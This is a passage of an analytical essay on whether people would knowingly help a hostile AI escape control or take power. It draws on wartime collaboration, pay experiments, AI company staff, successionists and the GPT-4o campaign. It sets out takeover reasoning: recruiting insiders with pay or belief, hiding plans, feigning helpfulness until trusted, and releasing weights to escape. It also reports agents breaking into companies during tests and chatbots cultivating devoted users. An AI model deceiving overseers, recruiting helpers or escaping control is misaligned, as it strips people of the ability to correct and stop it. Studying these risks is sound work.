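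Places whose regiments had served under Pétain at Verdun later had about 7% more collaborators per head than other places, though the two groups had voted similarly in 1914 and lost similar shares of their men in the war. Service at Verdun after he left made no measurable difference, and neither did service under him elsewhere before Verdun. Cagé and colleagues conclude that veterans who shared in Pétain's glory made his politics more respectable. The version they published in 2023 also finds that the two groups' voting diverged, especially after Pétain had openly taken authoritarian positions.

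Money doesn't seem to explain the result. If people had collaborated because a connection with Pétain brought them contracts, the effect should have been strongest among economic collaborators, but it was about the same for every type of collaborator. This test has limited statistical power because only 1,550 people were in the economic category. More convincing evidence comes from women and people born after 1914, who couldn't have served at Verdun but also collaborated more in these places.

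The effect is modest in absolute terms. Fewer than one French person in 400 was on the list, so 7% more means less than two extra collaborators per 10,000 inhabitants. The average municipality had fewer than three listed collaborators, and many had none. The researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms so they could include municipalities with none, and the exact percentage depends somewhat on that choice.

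The same places had about 8% fewer civilian resistance fighters late in the war, but more people in the early escape and intelligence networks and among the soldiers who joined Charles de Gaulle. Some of those who had learned to admire military heroes evidently followed de Gaulle instead of Pétain. An occupier can apparently use a respected local leader to recruit some people whom money wouldn't attract. Germany didn't create Pétain's reputation, though, since he had earned it by fighting Germany.

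### Ruling through locals

Germany's practice of governing through local officials may also have reduced resistance. Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, compared French municipalities on either side of the line between the German-run and Vichy-run zones. They treated the line's exact local position as arbitrary, so municipalities close to it should have differed only in who governed them. They found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side and attributed this to cooptation, since groups with a share of power had less reason to fight. Violence was worse in areas dominated by groups that Vichy had shut out.

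Matthew Kocher and Nuno Monteiro disagree, arguing in *Lines of Demarcation* (2016) that the natural experiment is only as reliable as the history behind it. In a later summary, *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*, they explain that the Germans had drawn the line partly to keep strategic railways on their own side. Resistance groups, often in coordination with the Allies, attacked those railways to stop the Germans from moving troops. The German zone had more attacks because it had more worthwhile targets, regardless of what local people thought of their rulers.

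*Lines of Demarcation Appendix* (Kocher and Monteiro 2016) separates municipalities with a double-track railway from those without one. Within 20 kilometres of the demarcation line, those with the railway had about one armed attack each, and the others about 0.3. Within each group, the differences between the zones were small enough to be due to chance. Only 130 municipalities had a double-track railway, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect of local rule. Still, it is hard to keep much confidence in the original result.

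Evidence from northern Italy also suggests that direct rule was harsher. *The Political Legacy of Nazi Annexation* (Cannella, Makarin and Pique, 2021) compares the areas that Germany governed itself after 1943 with those governed by Italian Fascists. Near the boundary, the German-run side suffered more political persecution and violence, and after the war it gave more support to radical opposition parties. These findings don't show how many people helped the occupiers, but they do suggest why an official might have believed that staying in his post would spare his town something worse.

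### Occupied Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 provides newer but much less complete evidence, because people in occupied towns can't speak freely and many known cases come from Ukrainian prosecutors or from people who escaped. *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2023) reports that Russian planners thought they needed about 8% of the population to collaborate, willingly or under pressure, to keep control of an occupied area. That is far more than the share of people convicted in any western European country after 1945, but it presumably includes many people whom no court would punish.

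The mayor of Kupiansk, Hennadii Matsehora, handed over his town within days of Russia's 2022 invasion and said he did so to avoid bloodshed. The mayor of Melitopol, Ivan Fedorov, refused to cooperate, so Russian soldiers abducted him that March and a local councillor, Halyna Danylchenko, took his place. Mayors were fairly replaceable because the Russians needed somebody in the office and didn't much care how well that person did the job.

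Nuclear engineers are harder to replace. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in March 2022 and left the Ukrainian staff to run it under guard. The engineers had their own reason to stay, since walking out might have caused an accident near their homes. In the autumn, the Russian state nuclear company took over and pressed them to sign contracts. Soldiers seized the plant's director, Ihor Murashov, and expelled him to Ukrainian-held territory a few days later. Yurii Chernichuk, the chief engineer, accepted the director's job.

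Many others left or wouldn't sign. In February 2024, the International Atomic Energy Agency said the plant had 4,500 staff, compared with about 11,500 before the war. By then none of its six reactors was supplying electricity, so the occupiers could manage with fewer people. We don't know whether they could have kept all six running with the staff who agreed to stay.

Russia has used rewards and deprivation together in occupied Ukraine. It offered teachers from Russia several times their normal pay to work in schools there, partly because many local teachers had refused. It has also required a Russian passport for many jobs, pensions and medical treatments. A diabetic who takes the passport to get insulin has obeyed Russia, but Russia doesn't seem to have bought his loyalty.

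Ukrainian law has had trouble distinguishing collaboration from ordinary work under occupation. In March 2022 parliament criminalised several kinds of collaboration. Human Rights Watch's *All She Did Was Help People* (2024) criticises the law for covering people, such as municipal workers, who had continued to provide ordinary public services. Dutch and Belgian officials faced a similar question in 1940 about whether continuing to do a useful job for their neighbours counted as helping the enemy.

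### What an AI would be missing

The occupations show that a hostile power can get extensive knowing help for several years, including from people in key positions. In this respect, they support the thesis much more strongly than an obedience experiment that ends after an hour. They are also evidence against the expectation that people would refuse to help an AI simply because it is hostile.

But Germany got most of this help after it had won. It had troops in every city and more than a million French prisoners of war to bargain with. In 1942 it offered to release one prisoner for every three skilled workers who volunteered to go to Germany. It could also stop food deliveries, and it paid for its purchases with its victims' taxes. In the inequality above, it could make *r* as large as it liked. An AI that has not yet taken over has *w*, the money it can pay, and perhaps some blackmail. If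 the official needs 15 to overcome his conscience and the AI can offer only 10, the occupations are not evidence that he will accept.

The chance of failure, *q*, is also very different. In the summer of 1940 a French prefect could see that France had lost. A technician asked to help an AI escape its developer's control has good reason to expect that the developer and the police will win and find out what he did. The AI therefore needs help when people have the most reason to refuse, and might get help easily once it no longer depends on so few people. An AI could try to look stronger than it is, for example by claiming to control systems it has never entered, but that would again be deception.

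An occupying power also has less need for secrecy than an AI that does not yet control the police. People in occupied Paris could not report the Germans to the authorities, because the authorities were working for the Germans. A refusal deprived the occupier of a helper but did not expose a secret plan. Anyone who refuses to help the AI can still report it to the police.

The closest parallel is an AI that gains control of an institution and inherits its staff. Most French policemen never chose to serve Germany. They kept obeying the same superiors, who reached an agreement with the SS. If an AI controlled a ministry, its clerks might keep coming to work even after they knew who was in charge, for the sake of their salaries and the people who depended on them. The AI would still have to gain control of the ministry first, whereas Germany gained control of French institutions by invading.

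## Working for employers and causes one distrusts

Officials in occupied countries had reason to fear the occupying army if they refused to cooperate. In peacetime, people who think their employer does harm can usually resign, yet many stay. Some accountants at cigarette companies hope their own children won't smoke, and some people building the most powerful AI systems say publicly that such systems might kill everyone. If people will knowingly do work that they think could end in disaster, perhaps a hostile AI could recruit them without lying.

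### Leaving, complaining and staying

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman sorted people's responses to an organisation that is going wrong. Exit means leaving, for example by resigning. Voice means trying to change things by complaining, arguing or organising. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people put off leaving, which can give their complaints time to work. Someone can combine exit with voice by resigning and telling the newspapers why.

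Leaving an organisation is less satisfying when it is a danger to everybody. A passenger who gives up on a bad airline never has to fly with it again, but an engineer who leaves a company that makes something dangerous is still exposed to the danger. Hirschman noticed that, as a result, the worse such an organisation becomes, the more its members may feel they have to stay to prevent something even worse.

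Hirschman was thinking partly of officials who doubted the Vietnam War but went on working for President Lyndon Johnson. Johnson is said to have greeted one of them, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Once everybody expected Moyers to object, they could hear him out and carry on as before. Hirschman thought that a dissenter in this position gives up his best weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

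People also come to do harmful work gradually, as Milgram's participants did by raising the shocks 15 volts at a time. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, describes something similar over his whole career. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he writes that he long played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" to keep doing work he loved.

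Loyalty to colleagues can keep people at far worse tasks. In July 1942 the German policemen of Reserve Police Battalion 101 received orders to shoot about 1,500 Jews, mostly women, children and old people, at Józefów in Poland. Their commander offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen of some 500 men accepted. More dropped out after the shooting began, but the historian Christopher Browning estimates in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that at least 80% of those assigned to shoot kept shooting to the end.

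Browning stresses that a man who stepped out left the killing to his comrades and risked their contempt. Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion, argued that the men killed willingly because they hated Jews. On either account, the men knew what they were doing and could have refused without punishment. This makes the case some of the strongest evidence that knowing help is easy to get.

### What people charge to work for a harmful employer

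Higher pay is a simpler explanation for why people take most jobs they disapprove of. The economist Robert Frank asked final-year students at Cornell University to choose between pairs of jobs that differed only in the employer. In *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996), he reports that almost nine in ten would rather write advertisements for the American Cancer Society than for Camel cigarettes. The median student wanted another $15,000 a year to switch to Camel. The average was about $24,000, because a few students wanted far more.

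Those were large sums for a new graduate in the 1990s, but a student loses nothing by naming a high price for a hypothetical job. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, studied actual wages. They asked students, and separately a sample of 303 people broadly representative of German- and French-speaking Switzerland, to rate how immoral various industries were, then compared the ratings with tens of thousands of wages from a national survey.

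Industries that people rated one standard deviation more immoral paid between 7% and 15% more per hour, depending on which industries the researchers included and who rated them. The researchers controlled for age, experience, managerial duties and several other factors, but an industry such as moneylending may also pay well for reasons unrelated to morality.

To isolate the effect of moral concerns, the researchers created a small labour market in a laboratory. First, 240 participants, mostly students, played a game in which they could earn more by lying about a die roll. A lie could cost another player money and reduce a donation that paid for children's malaria treatment. The researchers classed the roughly 27% who lied for their own gain as less concerned with morality than the rest.

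The participants then bid for work in groups of six, over 15 rounds. The job was to advise a client who had to pick one of ten options without knowing what they did. In some groups, the adviser had to recommend the only harmful option and assure the client that it would save the most children. That option paid the client nothing and took one malaria treatment away from the donation. In the other groups, the adviser recommended a harmless option. The jobs were otherwise the same, and everyone in a group could see who had taken the work.

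Almost everybody bid for the harmless job in every round. People who had lied in the game bid for the harmful job 91% of the time, and the others did so 62% of the time. Of those others, 21.5% never bid for it, although they could have asked for up to 50 francs and the harmless job paid about 3. Employers had to pay about 2.60 francs more per round for the harmful advice, and on average they filled fewer than four of their six vacancies.

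The difference in pay grew over the rounds, even though people who refused kept seeing others earn good money. This is a little reassuring after the evidence that people give in when someone repeatedly offers them the same immoral choice. It seems that some people give in and others can keep refusing for a long time.

These numbers are encouraging, though, for an employer that needs only replaceable workers, since it can roughly double the pay and hire the people who mind least. If an employer needed one particular person, there is a fair chance that person would refuse the job even for 50 francs.

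### When someone else would do it anyway

A person who refuses to give harmful advice in that experiment may prevent some harm, because no one may take her place. But if she refused a job at a large company, someone else would probably start within a few weeks. She may even do some good by taking the job, if she is more careful than the person who would otherwise have it.

Schneider and colleagues tested this reasoning in a second experiment with 354 people. Hired workers had to send Americans a false statement that played down gun deaths among children. They also had to move money from a donation for Everytown, a gun-safety group, to one for the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against gun controls and which most participants disliked. Every round had four jobs, and a computer did the work if too few people wanted them at an acceptable wage, so refusing a job did not stop the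 work from being done.

A worker who accepted, however, could reduce the harm. She could give up 0.20 francs of her pay to move 0.40 francs between the charities instead of 0.60, while the computer always moved 0.60. Anyone who cared only about results should therefore have been eager to get the job.

The people who cared more about morality still bid less often, in 79% of rounds compared with 97% for the people who had lied in the dice game, and they asked for more money when they did bid. In the last five rounds, harmful work paid almost 60% more than a matching job that moved money to Everytown. One participant gave up their earnings and left, knowing that this wouldn't affect the donations.

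Many people, then, don't want to be the one who does the harm, even if it would happen anyway, but they aren't a majority. The more scrupulous participants still bid in about four rounds out of five, more often than in the malaria experiment, where refusing could help. The two jobs were too different for a strict comparison, but we would expect this gap if "someone else would do it" weakens people's reluctance without removing it.

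The hope of doing good from inside was also partly justified. Workers gave up pay to reduce the harm in about 34% of the harmful jobs and did the full amount of damage in the rest. Workers in the beneficial job gave up pay to increase the benefit only about 17% of the time. The researchers had expected workers to give up pay more often in the beneficial job. Part of the explanation may be that harmful work paid better and left people with more to give away. When the researchers adjusted for wages, the difference shrank to 10 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

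### The people who build AI

Staff at AI companies are the closest current example of people who work on something they fear. On 28 July 2026, employees of several companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about AI's growing role in developing new AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatures that day, from staff at companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary.

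In Hirschman's terms this is a mild form of voice. The signatories didn't threaten to stop work, and they called on the government to prepare for a slowdown rather than on their employers to start one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, so his employees risked little by signing. OpenAI published a statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that the world might one day need to pace AI progress and that the company hoped to contribute to the work.

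Some staff have been much blunter about the danger. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems want what their makers intend. In September 2026 he wrote that he and his colleagues really do believe AI could kill all humans, and that he personally put the chance of this at more than 10% within a decade. He also wrote that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. Marks thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors would get ahead.

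Hubinger's estimate is high but not eccentric. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about such an outcome caused by losing control of advanced AI.

Hubinger and Marks were responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked for three years on training AI models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He left in September, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't properly understood what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but felt they had to win the race because they believed no rival would be as careful. He told *Time* that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and focused on making their own part of it as safe as they could.

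David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later. He had written the safety reports for 12 of its launches over three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that the problem was the company's culture rather than a missing rule. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's method of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures.

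Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an outside testing organisation. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, because falling behind would harm them too much. He had planned to explain his departure later, but Coxon's resignation prompted him to do it sooner.

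All three resigned and spoke out, and people paid attention. But only a few people have done this, and more than a thousand signed the letter and went back to work.

### Whether they should stay

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, now works at Anthropic. He defended that choice in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He thinks the world is handling AI very badly and says that if everyone agreed with him, they would probably pause its development. But he doesn't think he can bring about a pause by leaving.

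Many critics see the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like them all to slow down but none dares to do it alone. If that were right, Karnofsky says, joining the race would make him part of the problem. He thinks the critics are wrong because too many of the companies don't want to slow down. Some of their leaders don't believe in the danger, and others might accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of owning the most successful business in history. If Anthropic gave up, these companies would be delighted and would hire some of its staff. He expects that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies.

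He also thinks a leading company can do things that an outside group can't. It can make safety measures so cheap that competitors copy them. Its reputation for responsibility can attract staff, which can push other companies to act more responsibly. It can also study powerful models and how people use them, and tell the world what it learns.

The Swiss experiments give some support to the point about recruitment, since they suggest that employers who seem immoral have to pay more. But workers in the second experiment did not accept less money for beneficial work than for neutral work, so a company may gain more from not looking bad than from looking good.

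Karnofsky is open about being married to Anthropic's president and co-founder, and he says he could never have offered a charity the neutrality it would want. He doesn't think everyone who cares about AI safety should work at Anthropic, and he admits that people dispute whether some of the companies' best-known safety methods have reduced the danger or mainly made the products more useful.

Bengio argued the opposite in October 2026, that people who put safety first should leave the companies. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, mainly that companies have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to sell. He rejects each company's belief that it must win the race because only it would behave morally, and he thinks none of them is prepared to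 safely build the systems they are racing towards. He has an interest too, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit developing a safer kind of AI, and wants some of the people who leave to work with him.

Much of this disagreement is about two quantities that nobody can measure. Suppose a researcher's safety work lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million, but her presence also helps her company move faster and attract other good people, which raises the chance by two in a million. She does harm on balance, even if she spends all her time on safety. If the numbers were reversed, she would do harm by resigning. Her own judgement of which is larger is unreliable, because her salary, friendships and pride in her work all bias her towards thinking she does more good than harm.

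Karnofsky's description of the other companies looks less convincing now than when he gave it. By September 2026, the chief executives of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already described the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, which Karnofsky denies. He said he would be embarrassed if everybody secretly wanted to slow down. Still, chief executives can call for a slowdown without wanting one, and their companies have kept training new models.

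### When staff refused

In 2018, Google employees made their company change its mind about helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video. About 4,000 employees eventually signed a letter to tell the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

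The employees were in a strong position because Google needed them, other companies would readily have hired them, and the contract brought in a tiny part of Google's revenue. As a group they were key position-holders for Google but not for the Pentagon, which continued Project Maven with other contractors, including the data company Palantir.

Later protests have been less successful. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In February 2025 the company removed the promise about weapons from its AI principles.

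In 2026 nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. The signatories urged their employers to hold to similar limits. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to take over the arrangement Anthropic had turned down.

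The Pentagon would have few equally good alternatives if Google and OpenAI both refused, but if only one refused, the other could take the work. The employees seem to have understood this when they chose the title.

### How far distrust is from hostility

These people believe that their work might help to kill everyone. A 10% chance of extinction doesn't make them quit, and it is unclear what would. This might suggest that an AI could recruit them openly.

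But AI company staff don't believe that their employers want to kill everyone. Coxon and Robinson distrusted their employers' judgment, not their intentions. Hubinger's job is to reduce the risk he describes, and he can reasonably think the risk would be higher without him. Similarly, a surgeon who operates on a patient with a 10% chance of dying isn't showing a willingness to murder one patient in ten.

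Some reasons for staying would still apply if the employer were an openly hostile AI. The AI could pay well, a replaceable worker could tell herself that others would do the job, and her colleagues might still be there. But she could hardly hope to do good from inside unless she meant to sabotage the plan, in which case the AI would be paying someone who was working against it. The hope of doing good from inside seems to be a large part of why people like Hubinger stay.

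The policemen at Józefów had no such hope, and most of them still obeyed a plainly murderous order. Their obedience shows that people don't always refuse to serve a purpose they know is terrible. But the policemen were killing strangers for their own state, and they could go home to their families afterwards. An AI that planned to get rid of humanity would be asking its helpers to endanger their own families too.

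AI company staff could also help a hostile AI without knowing it. In the same interview, Karnofsky suggests that the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to stay honest, helpful and harmless for as long as necessary, while people gave it more responsibility and made its successors more capable. It would need no accomplices, because its developers would be doing what it wanted as part of their ordinary jobs.

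Such an AI would only have to keep its developers from becoming sure that it was dangerous, since many of them already work on systems they aren't sure are safe. The events of summer 2026 give some idea of how much evidence it might take to make them sure. After AI agents broke into outside companies during tests, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated. But Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. Most of the staff stayed, though they might have acted very differently if they had learned that an AI was planning to take over. An AI with such a plan could therefore gain more from hiding it than from offering any salary.

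## People who would help out of conviction or attachment

An AI that meant to replace humanity would have to hide its plan from most people who work at AI companies, but perhaps not all, because a few think AI ought to replace us. Many more people think AI systems may deserve rights, and some are deeply attached to a particular chatbot. People with these motives might knowingly help an AI for little or no pay.

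### How belief changes the price

In the section on money, a person accepted a job when the pay exceeded the cost of her effort, her bad conscience and the risk of getting caught. A believer also gets something from the act itself. If *b* is the value she places on helping the cause, she helps when

*w* + *b* > *e* + *m* + *pL*

Suppose the AI offers the bookkeeper $4,000 to lease the warehouse. He values his time on the job at $500, wants $2,000 to act against his conscience, and wants another $3,000 for what he sees as a 5% chance of losing $60,000. That comes to $5,500, so he turns the job down. A woman who thinks that deleting an AI is like killing a person faces the same work and the same risk, but her conscience favors helping. If she values saving the AI at $10,000, she will lease the warehouse for nothing and even pay the electricity bill herself.

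She also needs less supervision than a hired bookkeeper, whose silence the AI can't check. She has her own reason to keep quiet, because she wants the computers to keep running. If the wiring can't carry forty computers, she may call an electrician before anyone tells her to. The theory of engaged followership predicts this kind of initiative from people who identify with a cause.

Conviction can also keep people helping when their prospects get worse. For $4,000, the bookkeeper would take the job only if he thought the chance of getting caught was below 2.5%, while the woman would do it unpaid at any risk up to almost 16%. Some French collaborators fought on in 1944 when people with weaker convictions were changing sides.

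An AI would have trouble finding believers where it needed them. If one adult in a thousand would knowingly help an AI take power, there would be plenty of people to lease warehouses, but the chance that a group of 20 key people included a believer would be only 2%. Believers also tend to talk about what they believe, so the police can find them as easily as the AI can. And unlike a courier who doesn't care which locker he uses, believers have opinions about how to serve the cause. One who thinks an order betrays the cause may refuse it, or leave and take half the other believers with her.

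### People who want AI to replace humanity

In September 2025 an invited audience met in New York to discuss what kind of AI would deserve to take over from us. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. The organiser, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, described humanity as a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, and asked whether AI might carry it further. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with" no humans surviving, because AI had learned from human writing and something of us would live on in it.

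Vox calls these people AI successionists. Others have expressed similar ideas less bluntly. Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on machines that learn by trial and error. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, which we should embrace with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

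There seems to be no survey of how many people agree with successionism. Vox says it is not a fringe view, while a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* calls it a niche position with some influential believers. According to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks the believers are few but hold very influential posts.

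If Lanier is right, successionists are an exception to the rule that believers are seldom in the right place. An AI trying to escape from its developer would want help from the developer's own staff, and successionists seem to be most common there. If one in 20 of the relevant staff were a committed successionist, the chance of finding at least one among 20 key people would be 64% instead of 2%. The one-in-20 figure is invented, and expressing successionist views over cocktails is weak evidence that someone would sabotage their employer. There is no public report of a successionist doing anything of the kind.

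Most successionists also wouldn't support just any AI. Faggella's symposium was about a "Worthy Successor", and some attendees wanted to merge with AI rather than be replaced by it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* is readier to accept AI successors if they are conscious, are distinct individuals rather than a single hive mind, and care about things like art and philosophy. Readers of *Alignment and Succession*, an essay on the ideology, disagree about whether it is fair to rule out every form of successionism. An AI that wanted these people's help would have to meet their conditions or lie about meeting them. If it wasn't conscious and planned to fill the universe with something dull, telling the truth would probably lose it most of its natural supporters.

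Successionism may become more popular. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that AI risk is painful to think about, and that people will be drawn to ideas that present our replacement as heroic or inevitable. This is plausible, but people who adopt an idea to feel better may not take risks for it. The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church in 2015 to worship a god based on AI, and it got a lot of press coverage but few worshippers.

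### AI rights as a motive

Concern for AI systems themselves is much more widespread. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports surveys of American adults from 2021 and 2023. In 2023, one in five thought some AI systems were already sentient (able to have feelings), and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. The researchers and the forecasters they consulted had expected less concern.

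The same survey gives little sign that people would want such an AI in charge. In 2023, 69% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, and in a supplementary survey, 47.9% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Someone can want a being to have rights and still prefer that nobody builds it. The survey also didn't measure what people would give up for an AI's sake.

Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's argument that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that they might eventually assert their place as our successors. To someone who holds this view, helping an AI escape would be like helping a slave escape, and breaking the law to do it might seem admirable.

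One man lost his job after acting on such a belief. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing a chatbot called LaMDA, became convinced that it was a person. "I know a person when I talk to it," he told the Washington Post. He invited a lawyer to talk to LaMDA, which he said had asked for one, and published some of his conversations with it. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and later dismissed him. The company said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient.

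Lemoine had inside access, knew he was helping an AI against his employer's wishes, and did it without pay. In those respects he was the sort of helper a hostile AI could use. But he acted openly because he wanted to persuade people. Helping an AI escape would have meant secretly copying it to another computer, and there is no reason to think he would have done that.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

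A person may also help an AI because she is fond of it, whatever she thinks about AI in general. Many people liked GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT, for its warm, chatty manner. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so loudly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, since only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

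The petition *Save GPT-4o* called the model "a source of comfort, and even a friend to many". It objected that the 0.1% figure was misleading, because ChatGPT had been switching people to newer models automatically and free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. One post collected in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reads "4o was my safe haven".

Lai studied 1,482 posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% said the writer depended on it for work or other practical tasks. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with it, 29% mentioned users' rights, and 28% said nothing else was as good. So the campaign included people who loved GPT-4o, people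 who were used to it, and people who mainly resented a company taking away something they had paid for. Only the first group seems likely to do much for the AI's own sake.

*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), gives several measures of how far people went to save GPT-4o. These measures appear here with figures from OpenAI and Wu.

| What people did | How many |
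|---|---|
| Chose GPT-4o on a given day in January 2026 | 0.1% of ChatGPT users, probably several hundred thousand people |
| Signed the main petition to keep it | 23,930 by October 2026 |
| Posted on X with the campaign's hashtag | 6,270 accounts in eight months |
| Signed a petition to release its weights | 472 |
| Held a vigil outside OpenAI's offices | about 30 |

These are not successive steps taken by the same people. Few of the petitioners lived near San Francisco, where the vigil took place, and the petition about weights was less well known. But the number of people taking part falls steeply as the effort rises, even though nothing on the list is illegal or dangerous. Some people went to more trouble and built their own versions of GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

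The campaign is good evidence that attachment lasts. Eight months after the retirement, supporters were still posting every day and making new proposals. They had begun by demanding GPT-4o back, but by the summer of 2026 they would settle for a promise that OpenAI would not delete it.

The campaigners' request to release the model's weights is more relevant to a takeover than they probably intended. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once they are public, anyone with enough computers can run it and no company can switch it off. A release would therefore help an AI that wanted to escape. GPT-4o had no known plan to escape, and the campaigners made their request openly to the company that owned it. Still, *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a 2026 paper that tests users' claims about the model, mentions a researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally responsive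 can lead people to oppose its retirement. GPT-4o apparently had this effect without trying to, so an AI that tried might be much more effective.

### Users who act for a chatbot's "persona"

In 2025 some users went beyond defending a chatbot and began to work for one. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) draws on hundreds of Reddit accounts, most of them belonging to ChatGPT users. From about April, people reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a character with a name and a personality, which Lopez calls a persona. Many users introduced their persona to the public, posted its manifestos, and then started a project with it.

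Some projects were meant to spread personas. Users published short prompts to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and files that would let a persona reappear on another company's model. They built websites and discussion groups for "Spiralism", a vague mystical creed that Lopez thinks the chatbots largely invented. Several wrote texts hoping that AI companies would train future models on them. Others campaigned for AI rights, which Lopez considers the most honest of the projects.

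These people put in a lot of unpaid work, and many carried on after moderators removed their posts. Most of the work was typing, though, and required no special access. Lopez found that heavy users of cannabis or psychedelics, people with mental illness and people interested in mysticism were especially likely to get involved. Some successful software developers also got involved. Lopez has confirmed 115 cases and guesses, with little confidence, that there were between 2,000 and 10,000 in all. Even 10,000 would be about one in 80,000 of ChatGPT's users at the time.

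Lopez thinks users act partly from altruism and partly from an inflated sense of their own importance, which she says "the AI seeded and reinforced in them". A critic replied that her essay focuses on what the chatbots wrote, with little about what the users believed. Some users may have thought of it all as art. Their sincerity is hard to judge from Reddit posts, especially since a chatbot wrote many of them.

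### Whether it would be humans against machines

Some writers on AI risk argue that a conflict with AI would never be a united humanity against machines, because governments, companies, parties and movements each have their own interests. An AI could make money for a company, help a party win elections and give an isolated dictator military advice, and each would then have a reason to keep it running.

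Colonial history provides some support. Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital in 1521 with around a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, a long-standing enemy of the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans knew they were helping the Spanish attack the Aztecs, though neither they nor Cortés could have known that Spain would rule Mexico for three centuries.

This argument depends more on deception than it may seem to. In the usual version, the AI always has a reasonable-sounding reason for gaining power, so nobody is sure enough of the danger to take drastic action. The company and the party are partly informed helpers, because they see real benefits but are mistaken about the eventual outcome. The dictator might be a knowing helper, if he understood what the AI wanted and trusted it to share power with him afterwards.

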